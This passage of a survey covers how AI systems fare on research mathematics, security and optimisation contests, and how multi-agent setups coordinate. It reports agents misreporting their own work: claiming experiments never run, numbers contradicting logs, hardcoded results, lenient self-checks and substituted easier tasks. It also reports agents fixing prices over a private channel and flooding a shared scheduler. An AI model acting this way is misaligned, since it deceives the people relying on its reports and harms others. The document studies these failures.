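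The problems and scoring changed between rounds, so the gain doesn't measure progress exactly. The gain is still hard to explain without better models, because the new problems allowed proofs of up to twelve pages and Astra solved more of them for less than a third of ChatGPT's cost. The harness remained expensive, with ProofCouncil's two extra solutions costing about $926 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven.

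Citations improved less than the mathematics. The referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for their writing.

Humanize cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the problems, and all its solutions had major errors. Referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general tests. This conclusion calls for some caution because only one open-weight model took part, in one harness. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

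Developers can also try the older problems on their own. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system Ansatz passed all ten June problems, one with a partial result. Language models, not First Proof's referees, checked and passed its proofs, and the human solutions had been public since 10 June. Even if the proofs are correct, the result isn't comparable with the scores of systems that worked while the answers were still secret.

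### Finding and repairing software flaws

First Proof could count failures because its problems had known solutions. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, could do the same in its AI Cyber Challenge because it had planted flaws in real open-source software. In the final, whose results came out in August 2025, systems from seven teams had to find and repair these flaws without human help. A program could do most of the judging. It checked whether a system had shown that a flaw was real, and whether a repair removed the flaw without breaking anything else.

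A system earned up to 2 points for demonstrating a flaw and up to 6 for repairing it. It could earn up to 1 point by judging correctly whether a warning about the code was genuine. There was also a bonus for linking submissions that concerned the same flaw, and a penalty for linking them wrongly. The organisers rewarded speed by multiplying the points for finding, repairing and judging by

½ + (time left) / (2 × time allowed).

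A repair was therefore worth 6 points at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. A system that was right half the time kept about 94% of its points, and one that was right a quarter of the time kept about 68%. This is far more lenient than First Proof's penalty, which makes sense because a wrong submission used up computing time and not a referee's afternoon. The low value of a mere discovery also pushed teams to build systems that could repair what they found.

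Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung researchers led from Georgia Tech, won $4 million with about 393 points. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori followed with 219 and 211 points. Together, the finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which covers running the systems but not the two years of development.

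All three leading systems combined language models with conventional program analysis, especially fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing is inexpensive to run and produces evidence that a program can check, but it has trouble reaching code that responds only to very specific inputs. Trail of Bits used language models to suggest better inputs and a group of agents to write repairs. Theori relied more on models that read the code and picked out suspicious passages, with fuzzing as a second method. Team Atlanta ran several partly independent systems side by side, so that one could fail without ruining the whole entry. The ranking can't show which of these choices mattered most, because the systems also differed in almost every other way.

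### Optimisation without a known best answer

AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, holds contests on optimisation problems for which even the organisers don't know the best answer. Competitors submit programs, and the site scores each one by running it on a set of test cases. Unlike the agents on EinsteinArena, AtCoder's entrants have only a few hours and can't see each other's code until the end.

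In December 2025, ALE-Agent, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 among about 800 entrants, almost all of them people. Entrants had four hours to write a program to plan production in a simulated economy, where some machines make goods and others make more machines. A good plan builds enough machines while leaving enough time to make goods. ALE-Agent wrote and tested many versions of its program and kept improving the promising ones. Sakana AI said this cost about $1,300.

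A short deadline suits an agent that can test many ideas at once, so the result doesn't show who would have won with a week to work. The result also comes from one contest in a long series. An earlier version of the agent came 21st in contest 047 in May 2025. That July, an OpenAI system came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in a ten-hour final for AtCoder's top competitors.

### Teams that must explain their results

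Students at the California Institute of Technology planned Caltech Mathathon (2026), a contest that invited a hundred teams to spend 40 hours, from 9 to 11 October, working on open conjectures and new theories with leading AI models. The organisers offered more than $1 million in AI credits. The contest would judge the teams as well as their mathematics. After the 40 hours, each team would have to defend its results before mathematicians, who would assess how well the team understood them.

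First Proof's referees repeatedly found written proofs that passed over their hardest step. In a defence, a judge can ask the team to explain that step, and a team that has merely copied an AI's proof will probably struggle. But a team may defend an incorrect proof well or fail to explain a valid one. A single panel would also need more than 33 hours to hear a hundred teams for 20 minutes each. The organisers therefore planned to award some prizes at the event for promising and well-explained results, and others later, once mathematicians had had time to check the proofs.

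Hundreds of mathematicians signed an open letter urging the Caltech students to call off the Mathathon, according to Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*. LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had been set to sponsor it. The contest's website lists Anthropic as a supporter but not OpenAI. The website lists no winners or solved problems, so there is not yet evidence from the Mathathon that a live defence works better than written refereeing.

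## Fixed-budget tests and developers' own reports

Entrants in a refereed contest may spend very different amounts. In First Proof's June round, ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT. The organisers of a fixed-budget test avoid this by running every agent themselves under the same limits. Most of the best-known AI results in mathematics, however, come from companies that ran their own systems on problems they had chosen and announced what worked.

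The mathematician Terence Tao criticised developers' own reports in a 2026 lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list his complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős*: companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and parts of a solution may already exist in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models on the same problems. A system that solves ten problems is remarkable if it tried 20, but much less so if it tried 2,000. A fixed-budget test shows both how many problems a system tried and how many it solved.

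A drawback of fixed-budget tests is that agents can't use each other's work. On EinsteinArena, alpha_omega_agents published an arrangement of 594 balls that still had overlaps when KawaiiCorgi took it up. In a fixed-budget test, alpha_omega_agents would have scored nothing for that arrangement, and KawaiiCorgi would never have seen it. Such a test may therefore underestimate what many agents could do together, and it can't show whether working together helps.

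### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, is the strictest test of this kind on open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems it still listed as open. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre by August.

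An agent receives a conjecture in Lean and has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. It works in a sealed environment without internet access, but has software for calculations and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It can delegate work to subagents. The attempt ends when the agent succeeds, has spent $300 on the model, or has worked for 72 hours.

A program called Comparator then checks the proof in a second sealed environment. It confirms that the agent has proved exactly the original statement using only permitted axioms, and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. An agent therefore could not pass by tampering with its own copy of Lean or by redefining a term to make the problem trivial.

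Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Some of Astra's attempts went over the $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that ran to the limit had really cost $545 to $572. Epoch later corrected the scores, which removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because when Astra had really spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance.

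Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, while {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. {3, 5, 6, 7} also qualifies, and its largest number is smaller than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

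Epoch made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. These attempts don't count towards the score, but they raised the number of problems solved at least once to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
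| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. If Epoch had been a company announcing its successes, it might have reported only five solved problems, one of them 95 years old.

Across repeated attempts, Astra's failures were concentrated on the same problems. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the others, so repeating the same attempt would help little on most of these. A bigger budget per attempt might help more, since four of the successes cost over $300.

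Copies of one model didn't always find the same argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted the six disproofs of problem 74 into three distinct arguments and the four proofs of problem 126 into three. The sample is small and includes only problems that are relatively easy for the model, but it suggests that copies are less alike than in the worst case of the earlier arithmetic.

The score probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because they also have to write the proof in Lean. An agent that has a correct idea but runs out of money before formalising it scores zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long a formal proof can be. An OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages of prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because one established theorem wasn't yet in Lean's library.

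Epoch AI isn't entirely independent of the companies it tests. It discloses that OpenAI paid for the first FrontierMath problems and is so far the only buyer of access to the verifiers for another of the collections. These ties matter less here than they might elsewhere, because the Lean statements and the testing software are public and anyone with enough money can repeat the run.

### Follow-up papers in the sciences

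Most research doesn't produce results that Lean can check. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 research directions from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists chose papers they had written and proposed a follow-up to each that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a method for quantum computers can tolerate before its output fails. The agent received the original paper, its code and its data, and had to produce a new paper with supporting code and logs.

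Nine agents attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 submissions. Lee and colleagues fixed the hardware for each direction, with eight powerful graphics processors for six of them and an ordinary 32-processor server for the rest. They set no time limit and restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete. The budget was looser than Epoch's because a slow or wordy agent could use far more computing than a quick one.

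A submission had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every number in it must match an entry in the logs.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied everything the task required, such as a plan dated before the experiments began.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

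Lee and colleagues broke each condition down into specific questions, and a submission had to pass all of them to meet the condition. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks and questions, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents knew the conditions from the start, so failures reflected work they hadn't done rather than wrong guesses about the judging criteria.

The judge was an agent running on GPT-6 Astra that inspected the paper, code and logs. It graded each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. This removes many random errors, but strict grading magnifies the ones that remain. Suppose a flawless paper faces 50 questions, and each grading has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on any given question. Grading four times reduces the error to about 1.4% per question, but the paper would still fail at least one question about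 half the time. Repeated grading also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

| Agent's model | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed | Papers that passed every integrity question | Papers that passed at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 |
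| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

No submission met all three conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. Only one, from Astra, was both honest and complete, but it fell short of the scientist's standard. Judging errors can't explain most of these failures, because 104 submissions would still fail on integrity if passing 90% of the questions were enough. Judging errors could matter more for the order at the top, because Astra graded the test in which it came first, and a model may overlook the same faults in another paper that it overlooks in its own.

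### How agents' papers came to contain false claims

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 claimed work the agent had never completed. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. Only two invented results outright, presenting numbers written into the code as if the program had calculated them.

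False claims of completed work appear in half of all submissions, and they are harder to excuse than a paper that gives one setting while its code uses another. That mismatch may be carelessness, and some papers by human scientists would have the same fault. There is no human follow-up to grade in the same way, because nobody had pursued these directions before.

Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the same script, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Each later review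 relied on that report.

In 34 records, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method for modelling materials missed its data-efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three new materials it tried. It then wrote the paper around those results. This left the assigned problem unsolved, though it was not dishonest, since scientists may publish negative results. In 21 records, the agent had replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier.

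Lack of time doesn't seem to have held the agents back. DeepSeek's agent typically ran for 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's for 2.9, yet Sol's did much better. An agent's longer runs were also no better on average than its shorter ones. Extra hours don't help an agent that already treats its work as finished, so a stricter independent check during the work would probably help more.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

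Companies can give their own agents far more computing power than any outside organiser has. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

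OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. The agents described a vortex that spirals inwards and grows ever thinner and faster in a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force, so this counts as a solution, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI told some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

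Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. These equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. After the groups had worked separately for a while, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

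People therefore made important decisions during the run. They chose which problem to concentrate on, when to share ideas between groups and when to switch to a newer version of the model. OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the solution needed 10,000 agents or that the sharing helped, because it describes no similar group that had fewer agents or didn't share ideas.

The run used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, or roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $6.5 million. The actual cost could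 be quite different, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

The main dispute is over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI gave its model the problem only after hearing about their work. OpenAI agrees that a rumour, which it later traced to the two men, prompted its effort.

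Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the version of the Euler problem with an outside force, which differs from the version its agents solved. Outsiders can't test these claims without records that only OpenAI has.

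Tao was more worried about the effect on other mathematicians. In a comment that Willison quotes, he warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort before the original researchers finish, which gives them a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Programmers in the TopCoder experiment also worked less when rivals could see their code. A competitor that can finish the work in four days makes this problem worse.

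The mathematical result is better supported than the story of its discovery. Lean accepted the proof, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code doesn't match the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument. Mathematicians would still have to check the paper themselves or translate the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics.

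### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed the number of problems the model had attempted, about 4,000, most of them under one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

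Dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9%, doesn't show what share of open problems the model solves, because one family can cover several problems and some results are only partial. OpenAI also left out results that it didn't consider significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has urged OpenAI to list the problems that the model failed to solve, but it hasn't done so.

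Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it chose the 4,000 problems either. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because the questions are so specific that a person at the company is unlikely to have thought of them. A model that chooses its own questions could pick many that happen to suit it.

OpenAI says that it obtained nearly every result by giving one agent a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised readers to treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. It acknowledged that some results took several attempts, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. The text of an argument doesn't show how many attempts the model needed to find it.

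OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, so human readers must check the rest. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

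Those readers are making slow progress. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One of the best-known results is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, described it in late November as still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but that he wasn't sure anyone understood the proof.

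Bloom's list of 68 Erdős conjectures is a partial check that OpenAI didn't design. Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest before the release, so neither OpenAI nor its model could have picked them for being easy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of them had solutions by 29 October, many of which came at once in OpenAI's release, and links to the release's papers and Lean proofs. The model can therefore solve hard problems that outsiders consider important.

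Even if all 17 solutions had come from OpenAI's model, it would have solved a quarter of the list. That would be far more than the two Astra solved in Epoch's benchmark run, but OpenAI may have made more attempts or spent more on each. For a fair comparison, Epoch would have to run the new model itself, which it can't do on these problems once their solutions are in the model's training data.

OpenAI has disclosed less about a later claim. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, the announcement is evidence only that OpenAI believes the proof is correct.

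### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a much smaller run with much fuller records. The run concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

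Claude did so by combining several earlier results. In simplified form, the argument turns the zeros into a list of numbers, in which the positive ones come from zeros on the line and the negative ones from zeros off it. If the numbers add up to a positive total T and their squares add up to S, then at least

T² / S

of them must be positive. For example, if ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares to 10, at least seven must be positive. Mathematicians can estimate such totals from the prime numbers, so they can get a lower bound on how many zeros lie on the line without finding each one.

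The run began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. By Anthropic's account, most of his later messages were encouragement such as "keep going". He contributed no mathematics, but without his decision to continue, Claude might have stopped after the 650 failures.

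Anthropic published transcripts, including *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated record of one subagent's work over three and a half hours. The main agent had told it to pursue a particular idea. The subagent found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way that its instructions hadn't suggested. The transcript shows how one agent departed from a shared plan, which the summaries of the Navier–Stokes run don't show. The Claude run used only 31 million tokens, while OpenAI's agents used about 4,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes.

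A formal proof in Lean, written by Claude and an Anthropic employee, passes Comparator and strongly supports the new bound. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the paper. The company also thanks outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston for examining it at short notice, but does not quote their verdicts.

A single zero off the line would make the Riemann hypothesis false, so moving from 41.6% to 67.2% doesn't bring mathematicians two-thirds of the way to proving it. Anthropic doesn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American headlined its article *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Although Anthropic is open about this run, it doesn't say how many other famous problems its staff gave to Claude without success, so readers can't tell how often such runs work.

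In November, Alpöge claimed to have proved the whole Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. If he is right, all the zeros lie on the line and the August bound is obsolete. 72news.ru reports that researchers have verified the proof, but it doesn't identify them or explain how they checked it, and the same article calls the proof "supposed". A claim this important needs either a public Lean proof that outsiders have checked against the original statement, or a detailed review by number theorists who don't work for Anthropic.

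## Controlled experiments on how agents coordinate

EinsteinArena and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had no comparison group of agents that didn't share their work. Other researchers have made that kind of comparison in controlled experiments that keep the model and task fixed and change how the agents work together. The results vary widely by task. They also depend on whether a team had the same resources as a single agent, which is hard to arrange.

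### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws. In the first, 45 agents received the same prompt and could coordinate on a shared forum while they searched 15 projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. In the second, each agent searched an assigned part of the code and had no contact with the others.

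With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Coordination seems to have tripled the number of flaws found per million tokens, from 3.2 to 9.9.

But the independent agents had instructions to look only in each project's core directories, which hold its main code. The coordinating agents could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the core. They found about 133 flaws inside it, or 4.9 per million tokens. They are still ahead, but a count of 21 is so small that luck could account for most of the remaining gap, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The calculation also slightly understates the coordinating agents' rate, because it includes the tokens they used outside the core but not the flaws they found there.

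Much of the advantage therefore came from where the agents searched. Developers probably give less attention to code outside the core, so it may contain more flaws that are easy to find. Agents could have searched that code without a forum if their instructions had allowed it.

The coordinating agents found 12 of the 21 flaws on the independent agents' list. The independent agents found only about 9% of the coordinating agents' core flaws, mainly because their own list was so short. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but the small overlap needn't mean that they are good at finding different kinds of flaw. An overlap of 12 is also what one would expect if the core code held about 230 findable flaws and each method had picked some of them at random.

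The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and added nine new flaws to the total. The coordinating agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with another 6.5 million tokens they would probably have found about 64 more. They also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects will eventually beat uncoordinated search. A test of that would need 45 agents with the same freedom to search anywhere but no forum.

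### Eighty agents building one game

Coordination is harder when agents build a shared program than when they search for flaws, because one agent's change can break what others have written. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version.

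As groups grew, a smaller share of their pull requests got merged. The drop was steepest for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests and completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured this by calculating what share of each agent's files other agents had written. An agent that wrote 95% of the only file it worked on would score 5%. Only Sonnet 5 had both a relatively high score and a high merge rate.

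None of the games was good. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. It made little difference whether the prompt let agents form their own teams, told them which kinds of team to form, or put one agent in charge as chief executive. The smallest group had ten agents, so the test doesn't show whether a single agent would have built a better game.

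*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for token use. When groups of agents built applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Total token use rose with group size throughout. These figures don't measure the quality of the applications.

### Separate agents making the same choice

In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, and several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code.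 Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

The Gemma challenge left open whether its agents converged because they shared a message board or because they were already alike. These cases suggest that similar agents can converge without a message board. The agents that chose the same branch name had all started at the same moment, so they probably hadn't copied it from each other.

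A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can be very harmful when every agent does. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this, but agents with a private channel also used it to fix prices.

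Anthropic expects agents from different owners to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. If most owners in a contest choose the same leading model, only the different backgrounds will add variety.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A team can know more than any of its members, but only if they tell each other what they know. Psychologists use a "hidden profile" task to test whether human groups do this. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first, and each knows a different important point in favour of the second. The second candidate is better, but the group will see this only if its members share these points and take them seriously.

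Anthropic gave tasks of this type to groups of four agents, with 400 trials for each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected if each group had decided by a single coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence when one agent had all of it. Human groups have the same weakness. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and someone who knows a fact the others don't either withholds it or drops it once the others agree.

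This failure should do less damage in a contest with a verifier. On the kissing problem, KawaiiCorgi could show that its rounding idea worked by submitting a valid arrangement, whatever other agents thought. Agents have no such check when they discuss which approach to try next or whether a written proof is sound.

### Shared notes and records in CORAL

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing on tasks much closer to those in open contests, including circle packing and the Erdős minimum overlap problem. Unlike AlphaEvolve, CORAL lets agents choose which earlier programs to look at, when to test an idea and what to write down.

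In CORAL, each agent works on its own copy of the code but can read and add to three shared folders. One holds every earlier attempt and its score, another holds notes, and the third holds reusable procedures and scripts. The agents can submit solutions for scoring but can't see the scoring program. To keep them from getting stuck, CORAL prompts them to reflect after every scored attempt, organise the shared notes after every ten, and try a different approach after five without improvement.

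Qu and colleagues ran one agent and then four on 13 tasks, and the four did better on all of them. Six of the tasks show how much the gains varied:

| Task | Model | Better score | One agent | Four agents | Attempts, one agent | Attempts, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program (cycles) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower | 1,350 | 1,103 | 56 | 596 |
| Packing irregular tiles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Higher | 80.2 | 84.2 | 33 | 67 |
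| Circle packing | MiniMax M2.5 | Higher | 2.3531 | 2.5391 | 29 | 46 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | MiniMax M2.5 | Lower | 0.39237 | 0.38311 | 42 | 58 |
| Transfers between clouds | MiniMax M2.5 | Lower | 849.4 | 672.8 | 11 | 12 |
| Balancing load between processors | MiniMax M2.5 | Higher | 0.128 | 0.129 | 6 | 26 |

The first task, which Anthropic had set as a test for engineers, had a previous best of 1,363 cycles. The four agents beat this easily, but they also made more than ten times as many attempts as the single agent. To test whether the extra attempts explained the gain, Qu and colleagues compared four sharing agents with the best of four agents working separately. They report that the sharing agents did better on all three tasks tested.

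It is right to compare four agents that share their work with four that work separately, but using the same number of agents doesn't guarantee equal effort. On the hardest tasks, each run continued until it stopped improving. If the separate agents made about 56 attempts each on the first task, as the single agent did, they made about 224 in total, less than half as many as the sharing group. Reading each other's work may have kept the sharing agents going when they would otherwise have stalled. That would be a real benefit, but the comparison can't distinguish it from the benefit of making more attempts.

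In 36% of attempts at the first task, an agent started from another agent's solution. Of those attempts, 17% improved on the best score, compared with 9% of all attempts. Two-thirds of the new records began this way. Agents presumably chose the most promising solutions to build on, so some of those improvements might have come anyway.

Taking notes helped even a single agent. One that couldn't write notes or reusable procedures reached 1,601 cycles on the same task, about 250 more than one that could. Going from one agent to four saved about another 250 cycles.

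The choice of model mattered even more on the 11 smaller tasks, which Qu and colleagues ran with both models. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent beat four MiniMax M2.5 agents on nine of the tasks and tied with them on the other two. The two models ran in different harnesses, though, so the choice of model may not account for the whole difference.

### One agent and a team on the same token budget

Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled effort more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. At Stanford, they tested four models on questions that require linking several facts, such as one asking for the birthplace of the director of a film that won a particular prize. They limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while working towards its answer. The members of a team had to divide the same budget that a single agent could use alone.

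The teams came in five designs. In the simplest, a planner split the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. In the others, agents worked on parts of the question at the same time, took on roles such as sceptic and fact-finder, debated each other, or answered separately and let a judge choose. These are the average scores for the single agent, the chain of agents and the debate:

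| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
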